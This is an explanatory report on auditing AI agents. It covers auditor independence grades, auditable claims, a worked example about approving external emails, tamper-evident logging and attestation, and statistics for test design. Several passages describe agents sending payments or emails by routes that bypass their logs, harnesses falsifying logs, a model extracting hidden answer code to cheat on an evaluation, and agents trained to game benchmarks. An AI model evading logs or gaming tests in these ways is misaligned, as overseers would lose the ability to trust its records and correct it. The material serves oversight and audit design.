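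Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their financial and advisory ties, and want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and would require other team members to disclose theirs. They also favour a cooling-off period before people move between auditors and auditees. They would still let a recent employee of a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, because there are so few experts.

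The best evidence on these remedies comes from outside AI. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than an agent's behaviour.

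Brundage and colleagues considered the evidence too thin to recommend any one payment model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Without waiting for a national scheme, the manufacturer could ask its bank to choose the auditor, sign a fixed three-year contract that it can't cancel over a bad finding, and have the auditor send each report to the bank and the manufacturer on the same day.

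### Grading independence

These remedies all concern people and money. An auditor that takes no money from the auditee can still miss what the auditee missed, because both rely on the same AI model or because the auditee wrote the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading three kinds of independence separately, each from 0 to 3. Principal independence (P) depends on who controls the auditor. Substrate independence (S) depends on how much the auditor shares of the auditee's substrate, meaning the model, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting that an AI system depends on. Evidence independence (E) depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

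| Grade | Principal (P) | Substrate (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in which outsiders can detect later changes |
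| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. For example, if a regulator's own auditor runs the auditee's model on the agent's account of itself, the scores would be (3, 0, 0) and the overall grade would be 0. If a vendor won't say which model an agent uses, S can't exceed 1, because otherwise companies could get a better grade by withholding the model's name.

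S applies only to the AI components of an audit. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's technology, and neither does a simple rule-based program. The program that matches the purchasing agent's log with the bank statement can therefore score a 3, as long as it gets the statement directly from the bank. If it reads the statement through the agent's own software connection, a fault in that connection could give both the program and the agent wrong data.

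The same grades apply when an AI agent is the auditor. If a model audits invoices that another copy of the model drafted, S is 0, no matter which firm runs the audit.

### How shared mistakes reduce the value of an auditor

A little probability shows why S matters. Let pA be the chance that the auditee misses a fault and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. The chance that both miss the fault is

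pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB)).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated reviewers both miss a fault, and the second adds the effect of shared blind spots. If both miss rates are 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. The chance that both miss is then 0.04 when ρ is 0, 0.12 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.20 when ρ is 1. The auditor's overall miss rate is the same in all three cases, but it catches 80% of the faults the auditee missed when ρ is 0, 40% when ρ is 0.5, and none when ρ is 1.

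Hiring more auditors of the same kind does little to help. For n auditors with the same miss rate and the same correlation between each pair, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to find how many independent auditors they are worth:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent auditors. A thousand with the same correlation would count as slightly less than two.

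Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing agents, so the figure may not apply to audits. A 1986 experiment found the same problem in software written by people. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. People find the same cases hard, so even an S of 3 doesn't guarantee that two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

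The formula for effective auditors also doesn't give the share of faults that a whole panel would miss. Suppose that each auditor misses 10% of faults and that each pair has a correlation of 0.44. If some faults always get past every auditor, a panel of nine would miss about 4.6% of all faults. If faults only vary in difficulty, the same panel could miss as few as 0.9%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed this out, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept it. Researchers would have to test panels of three or more auditors to find out which case is closer to the truth.

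### What the 5.9% figure means

Ghanem and Al-Bander write in their abstract that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model whose parameters they chose, and nobody has measured it in a real audit.

One example is a procurement agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags anything that doesn't match. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The grades are (1, 0, 1). If each agent misses 10% of faults and 90% of those misses have a cause common to both, the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the internal team then reports 60% of what its agent finds, it reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed (0.6 × 9.9%).

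When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the 90% between 80% and 95%, and the 60% between 40% and 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so it describes what a second, similar agent adds, not how well an internal audit department works.

The 5.9% applies to two types of fault: a supplier's note with hidden instructions that stop the agent from flagging a problem, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The model gives exactly zero for two others, an operator rewriting the log afterwards and secret coordination between the two agents. It assumes that neither leaves a trace in a log the operator can rewrite, so changing the 90% or the 60% does not change that result.

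The same model allows a comparison of different audits. The last column gives the result for whichever of the four types of fault the audit handles worst:

| Audit | P, S, E | Grade | Average over fault types | Worst fault type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
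| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, records from protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, records from protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If using several vendors' models helps less than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, the external firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The comparison between auditors is more useful than the exact percentages. An internal team with different technology and good records does far better than an external firm that runs the auditee's own model. A company that spends its whole budget on a well-known outside firm could end up with an auditor that is organizationally separate but relies on the same technology.

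### Why the lowest grade counts, and what can be said against it

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade as the overall score because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. An auditor under the auditee's control will approve anything, an auditor with the same model will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion. High grades elsewhere don't fix the weakness, but they would hide it in an average. The regulator's auditor, with grades of (3, 3, 1), would average 2.3 out of 3 while missing every rewritten log.

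Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several ways of combining the three grades, using all 64 possible sets of grades. Judged by the worst type of fault, the average gave an audit too much credit in 92% of the sets, the lowest grade in 27%, and the product of the three grades in only 16%. However, the product gave too little credit more often than the lowest grade did. The lowest grade was no better than the other methods at ranking audits from worst to best. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep it partly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest.

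This comparison is less independent than it looks, because in the model nothing else can make up for weak evidence, which favours any rule that punishes a low grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander changed one assumption, so that agents or operators who review their own work report 20% of the faults they catch instead of none. With that change, the average ranked audits better than the lowest grade did.

The three scales also measure different things, so a 2 for P may not be as good as a 2 for S, and splitting one level into two would change some audits' grades without changing the audits. This affects fixed pass marks most. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least (2, 2, 2) for high-risk systems, though they call their minimums placeholders until someone measures real audits. In their model, a (2, 2, 2) audit catches and reports 45.8% of the worst type of fault, while the internal team with (1, 3, 3)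 catches and reports 51.6% but fails the requirement.

A single grade also leaves out a lot of information. Among audits with a grade of 1, the model's worst-case results run from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades, with the lowest as a summary. They also note that the model doesn't account for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would look perfect. A high grade also doesn't mean the auditor asked the right questions or saw all of the records.

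The scheme handles ordinary outside records badly. The manufacturer can't alter its bank's copy of the March payments, so that copy is strong evidence by the definition of E. But under the written procedure, only records with particular cryptographic protections score 2 or 3, the provider's logs score 1, and everything else scores 0. Taken literally, the procedure would rank a bank statement below a log that the agent's provider can edit. In such cases, an auditor should follow the definition and explain the choice.

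On that reading, the manufacturer can get a fairly independent audit of its purchasing agent without much new technology. An accounting firm hired by the manufacturer scores 2 for P, and a rule-based comparison with statements sent directly by the bank scores 3 for S. The bank's records should score at least 2 for E, but only for conclusions about payments. To explain why the agent approved an invoice, the auditor has to rely on the agent's log, and E drops to 1 if the provider can rewrite that log.

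## Fixing the claims and the records that settle them

Even a fully independent auditor can't check the claim "our agent is safe". Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent paid a supplier twice in March and the supplier sent the extra money back. One auditor might call the agent unsafe because it paid twice, and another might call it safe because nobody lost money. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the claim includes no rule for what counts as safe. It also doesn't specify which payments count, what period it covers, or which records would show a failure.

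Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when, before anyone gives a verdict, its author has fixed the four entries of the audit worksheet: the policy and version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

The idea comes from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, the standard that Brown recommends for AI audits, an auditor must check before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The manufacturer could meet the same test by claiming that every payment over $10,000 that the agent made in March 2026 followed version 2 of its payment policy, which requires the finance director to approve such payments beforehand. This claim is much narrower than "our agent is safe", but an auditor could check it against the bank's statement and the approval system's log. One payment over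 $10,000 on the statement without an earlier approval in the log would prove it false.

Naming the writers lets the auditor grade the independence of the evidence, as in the scheme from Ghanem and Al-Bander.

The records also need the right fields. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. They admit this is "not a deep result", but it is easy to overlook when buying a logging product. A log of nine thousand payments with payees, amounts and times can't show whether anyone approved them if it has no approval field.

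### Three possible verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one of the agent's actions broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each action met the policy. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

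Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. A single unapproved payment contradicts the manufacturer's claim. To support it, the auditor has to rule out any unrecorded payments, even after finding nine thousand approved ones.

An auditor may feel pressure to change "undecidable" to another verdict. Treating missing records as violations could put a company in violation because a disk failed, while treating them as compliance would reward companies for losing records. The auditor can avoid both problems by reporting "undecidable" and leaving the consequences to the contract. For example, the manufacturer and its bank could agree in advance that an undecidable verdict lowers the agent's payment limit until the missing record is available. The manufacturer would then have a reason to keep good records, and the auditor wouldn't have to guess.

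### The case of the external emails

Zhao illustrates the method using records made up for teaching, without running an agent. In the example, a firm has a document agent that can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email".

Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs each one. A mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs deliveries and computes a hash of each attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data does.

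Zhao rewrites the firm's statement like this:

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
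| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The delivery log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out, and the grant log should hold a grant for each |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. An audit report should print the rewritten claim, because a "supported" verdict beside the firm's original sentence would mislead readers.

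Zhao then gives the auditor five different sets of evidence, labelled A to E.

**In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration.** The tool list lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration also includes an approval step. The auditor can report that the permissions are too broad but can't decide the March claim, because a configuration doesn't record which emails were sent.

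**In State B, three records agree.** The agent's log lists a grant for the email tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved that grant, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later and computed a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March holds only if the records match for every other delivery too.

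**State C is a confirmation without a grant.** The gateway delivered email tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no grant, and the authorization server's log has no grant covering the email either. If the server's log is complete for the period, this one email contradicts the March claim.

The claim fails despite the confirmation, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the internet draft that Zhao's example builds on, likewise warns that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but the auditor can report only that the interface logged a confirmation and that the required grant doesn't exist.

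**In State D, a record has been lost.** The agent's entry for tx-31 has no grant and no identifier to match it to entries in the other logs. The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable because the grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

**State E: The log passes its checks, but the gateway shows an extra email.** The agent's log has valid signatures and consistent hashes. However, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant covers the fourth email, but without proof that the agent sent it, the verdict on that email is undecidable.

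Only State C settles the March claim. Without it, the auditor could not decide the claim until they had matched every delivery to a grant. The inconclusive states still show the firm what to repair. The repair for State D is an identifier on every email the agent sends, and the repair for State E is a gateway that records which program sent each message. Zhao also suggests that the gateway check for a grant before delivering an email, which would have blocked tx-23.

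### What agents add to ordinary audit practice

Accountants would recognise all of these checks. They are harder to perform on agents because an agent often writes the only record of what it did and who approved it. Zhao sets out three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent and proves that no reliable rule can return "supported" without them.

The proof compares two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

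**An independent record of actions.** The auditor needs a record that would reveal an action missing from the agent's log. A company's bank and customers keep their own records of its dealings, and accountants check that the dealings in those records also appear in the company's books. An agent's log has no such outside record to be checked against unless someone builds one. The mail gateway can serve as one only if every external email passes through it, so the auditor has to test whether email can leave by another route.

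**Approval bound to the action's details.** The two-history argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's log shows that Alvarez approved an email, the log would look the same if the agent had invented the approval. If the authorization server recorded the approval and the recipient but not the attachment, the agent could have attached a different file after Alvarez approved. For the purchasing agent, the approval should therefore cover the payee, the amount and the bank account. If it covers only "pay invoice 4471", an auditor can't tell from it whether someone changed the account number afterwards. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, would tie each approval to the exact bytes of the request.

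A person can approve several actions at once. Zhao warns that people who face constant requests may start to trust the system too readily, and prefers a single approval for a limited batch of actions. An auditor can still check each action against that approval.

**A log's completeness and integrity need separate checks.** A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the agent's software wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event has an entry. State E's log showed no sign of changed entries but may still have been incomplete. Vendors often present evidence of integrity as if it also showed completeness.

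Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their log but never invent them, and that other systems accurately record what passes through them. The first assumption strengthens the impossibility results, since even a party that never invents an entry can defeat an auditor who reads only its log. The second is more doubtful, because the firm's own staff run the mail gateway and the authorization server. Those systems' logs are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. An auditor who suspects the firm would need records from outside it, such as those of the recipients' mail providers.

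### Hash chains

A hash chain links each entry in a log to the one before it. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which the software computes from those two values and the row's contents. In a simplified version for a log of payments, the software multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the payment, and keeps the last two digits as the new hash. The first entry uses 00 as the previous hash.

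| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 3 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | $450 | 3 × 20 + 450 = 510 | 10 |
| 3 | $75 | 3 × 10 + 75 = 105 | 05 |

If someone changes the second payment to $460, its fingerprint should be 20, but the log still has 10, so the check fails. Changing that fingerprint to 20 makes the third one wrong, because the third should now be 35. Deleting the second entry also makes the third fingerprint wrong. The toy rule is easy to get around, since a payment of $550 gives the same fingerprint as $450. Real systems use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

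The chain doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it. They can change the second payment and recompute everything after it, giving 20, 20 and 35, which is a consistent chain. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two rows already form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic design, acknowledges both weaknesses in that system's log, where the same administrators control the log and the program that checks it.

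Adding a secret key to each calculation stops people without the key from tampering undetected. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain in 500 trials, and the chain exposed every edit, deletion, reordering and forgery. However, the simulated attacker didn't have the key, and a company that audits its own agent usually does.

### Signatures

The writer signs an entry by combining it with a private key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry, so an outsider can't forge or alter it. Auditors can check signatures without gaining the power to write entries, which a shared secret would give them.

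The holder of the private key can still sign a false entry, or rewrite the log and sign it again. If the agent's own software holds the key, the signature proves only that the entry came from that software. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of logs from unprotected (lowest) through append-only and hash-chained to signed (highest). A signed log with half its events missing would still get the top rank. That is reasonable for a scale of integrity, but a buyer could easily take the rank to mean that the log is complete.

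### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint limits what the log's owner can rewrite. At agreed times, the owner sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone else. For the toy log, the manufacturer might send its bank "3 entries, 05". If the manufacturer later changes a payment and recomputes the chain, the log will end in 35, which won't match the bank's copy. Deleting the last entry will also be detectable, because the count will be wrong.

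A checkpoint can't reveal changes made before it was sent, so with daily checkpoints the operator has up to a day to rewrite an entry. Someone also has to check the log against the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a log is not tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will check it. They also warn that the owner might show different versions of the log to different people, so auditors have to compare the checkpoints they receive with one another.

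Frequent checking used to take a lot of computation because an auditor had to process the whole chain of hashes. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so an auditor needs only those along one path to the top. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million took 3 KB of data, compared with about 800 MB for a simple chain. Their method protects an event only after someone has entered it correctly.

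### Attested execution

Attested execution checks the program that writes the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) outlines the usual procedure:

1. The program runs in an isolated part of the processor that even the computer's administrator can't get into.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program and its settings, known as a measurement.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
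4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the number, with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with that of the approved program.

If the operator has replaced the logging program with one that skips large payments, the measurement won't match. But the approved program may itself skip large payments. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". So the auditor has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that measurement. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the auditor learns that a particular program ran but not whether it logs everything. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

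### The payment that nobody wrote down

Suppose that between the $450 and $75 payments, the purchasing agent paid $9,000 to an unknown account by a route that bypassed the logging program. The log still has three entries, with the fingerprints 20, 10 and 05. Every signature is valid and the bank's checkpoint matches. Attestation succeeds too, because the approved program ran correctly on the three payments it received. The sequence numbers have no gap, because the program numbers only the entries it writes.

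An agent that made only the three logged payments would have produced the same log. An auditor can't tell these two agents apart from the log alone, but can do so with the bank statement. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit and lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, since its recorder protects only the events that reach it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in real harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and usually write its log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed its check every time. The researchers had also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing it with the log exposed all 28 falsehoods.

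Logs can be incomplete without any dishonesty. The logs from an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, were missing some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model asked for several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model judged the frameworks from their source code, and a model from a second vendor reached the same overall result.

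Auditors need a second record because careful reading of the log misses many alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. Two of the models caught 49%. The third caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, comparing logs with the separate ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

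These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent that works for days. It also matters where the second record is made. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before showing the result to the model, so the false result entered the ledger of model traffic too. A separate record of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a software test had failed. Even a perfect copy of the agent's conversation with its model may contain the same false information as the agent's log, so a buyer should ask for a record made where the action takes effect, such as the bank's record of a payment.

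### Limits of the method

Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable". Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how long a check takes or how often two auditors agree.

The method suits rules that an auditor can check against fields in a record. A rule such as "the agent discloses no identifying information" instead requires someone to read the emails and judge what they reveal. Zhao also leaves for later work how to trace responsibility when one agent delegates to another. A company can also choose a policy that is easy to satisfy. If P-7 let one person approve a thousand documents at once, the agent could comply even if nobody read any of them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that records of decisions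 list what they do not establish, and an audit report could usefully do the same for each claim.

Even perfect records don't show what the approver understood. A valid grant for tx-19 shows that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but not whether that person read the file closely or just clicked through it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, and a log of approvals is not evidence of either. To find out, an auditor could interview the approvers, or slip some plainly wrong requests into the queue and count how many they reject.

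The verdict also doesn't establish who is legally responsible. Email tx-23 broke the firm's policy, but sending it may have been lawful, and an email that met the policy could still breach a client's confidentiality. Whether Alvarez, the firm or the agent's vendor is liable for the harm depends on the law, their contracts and facts that none of the three logs contain.

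## Testing the agent and reporting the result

An auditor can learn from records what the purchasing agent did in March, but has to run the agent on prepared cases to find out what it would do with a kind of forgery that nobody has sent it yet. Many mistakes in testing make an agent look better than it is, so the auditor needs to know how to recognize a mistake at each step.

### Fixing the version and configuration

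The auditor first records which system the test covers: the model and its version, the instructions, the tools, the permissions, the safeguards and, for a team of agents, each agent's role. A purchasing agent allowed to send $10,000 and one allowed to send $200,000 need separate entries, even if they run on the same model.

The system the auditor tests may not be the one that pays the invoices. The vendor may update the model during the test, or lend the auditor a copy with stricter settings. To catch an update, the auditor can run the same small set of invoices at the beginning, middle and end of the test. Agents vary from run to run, so one different answer means little, but a shift across the whole set suggests an update. To catch stricter settings, the auditor can compare hashes of the configuration files in the test copy and the live system. That doesn't work for a model that the vendor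 hosts and won't hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour and checking whether the deployed model matches it.

### Agreeing access

Next, the auditor and the company agree in writing what the auditor may see, whom they may interview and what they may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the final model and a second version that METR calls "railfree". OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

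Auditors can spot an outright refusal to share information more easily than selective disclosure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors pick random samples of logs themselves, compare a company's public documents with its private ones, and give employees a protected way to report what the company left out. At the highest levels of scrutiny, auditors would also check whether the company uses more computing power than its disclosed systems would need. The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train the agent to pass them.

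If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). They cite ISA 705, an international auditing standard, as a precedent. But ISA 705 is milder, since an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. That is closer to Zhao's "undecidable" verdict, which is the safer choice for a narrow claim. Readers may still reasonably trust the company less if the report mentions the refusal.

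### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same favourable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers:

| Level | Time | Access | Scrutiny | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, plus some internal information about the audited system | The auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system |
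| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | In the areas sampled, the company did what it says it does |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company carried out a sophisticated deception |
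| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, physical tests of hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat |

An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its findings rather than the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

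The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may catch mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A reader who suspects fraud therefore learns little from a report at either level. An AAL-1 audit also doesn't cover gaps between a company's documents and its practice, or dangerous abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such a short engagement an audit.

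They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and guessed that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. In the earlier calculation, the manufacturer's audit was worth at most $10,000, so even AAL-1 would be too expensive for it.

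Real engagements don't always fit one row of the table. METR's *Updates* describe how one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Three weeks is typical of AAL-1, but AAL-1 audits cover a single AI system and barely cover how a company supervises its internal agents. Readers should therefore check the time, access and methods separately, whatever level the auditors report.

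### Designing the scenarios

A scenario is a prepared situation with a rule for judging what the agent does in it. For the purchasing agent, one scenario might be an invoice from a known supplier with a new bank account number, and the agent passes if it asks a clerk to confirm the change. The auditor should draw most scenarios from the manufacturer's real mix of invoices, and test rare but dangerous cases, such as attacks, in a separate batch with a separate result. A combined failure rate would not show how often the agent fails in either kind of case.

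The auditor can find missing scenarios by sorting a month of real invoices into types and checking which types the test omits. This finds gaps in ordinary work but not attacks nobody has thought of. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Their results are similarly limited to the situations they simulated.

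It can also be hard to tell whether an agent does well on published scenarios only because training taught it to game them. Cotra (2026) warns of this problem with developers' alignment benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can check by writing new variants of the published scenarios. If the agent does much worse on the variants, the published score is not evidence of good behaviour.

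The scoring rule can also be wrong. According to METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. An auditor should therefore have a person read some of the passing results as well as the failures.

NIST published a draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2, in August 2026. A contract that refers to it should give the draft's date, because NIST may change the text before it issues a final version.

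### Running the tests

The auditor should log every run that starts, including those that crash. If the log lists 340 runs but the report covers only 300, someone has left out 40. Leaving out crashed runs would make an agent that crashes on difficult invoices look better than it is.

Auditors should also decide in advance how to count cheating. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. On METR's standard setup, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In such cases, an auditor should report two results, one that counts cheating runs as failures and one that excludes them.

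How many runs are enough depends on how rare a failure the auditor needs to find. Suppose the agent handles 300 test invoices without a single wrong payment. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. An agent with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once, so the auditor can rule out higher rates with reasonable confidence. But the manufacturer's agent makes nine thousand payments a month, so a 1% failure rate would mean ninety wrong payments a month. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so it matters whether the auditor dismisses one odd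 result as a glitch.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, an auditor needs about 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. At a rate of 4.1%, 72 runs are enough. An auditor who stopped after 100 runs would have a 45% chance of seeing no cheating from an agent with the 0.8% rate.

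### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These figures assume that each run is a fresh, independent draw from the agent's real work. Auditors usually repeat a limited number of scenarios, and an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for auditors gives the number of independent runs they are worth:

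300 / (1 + 9ρ).

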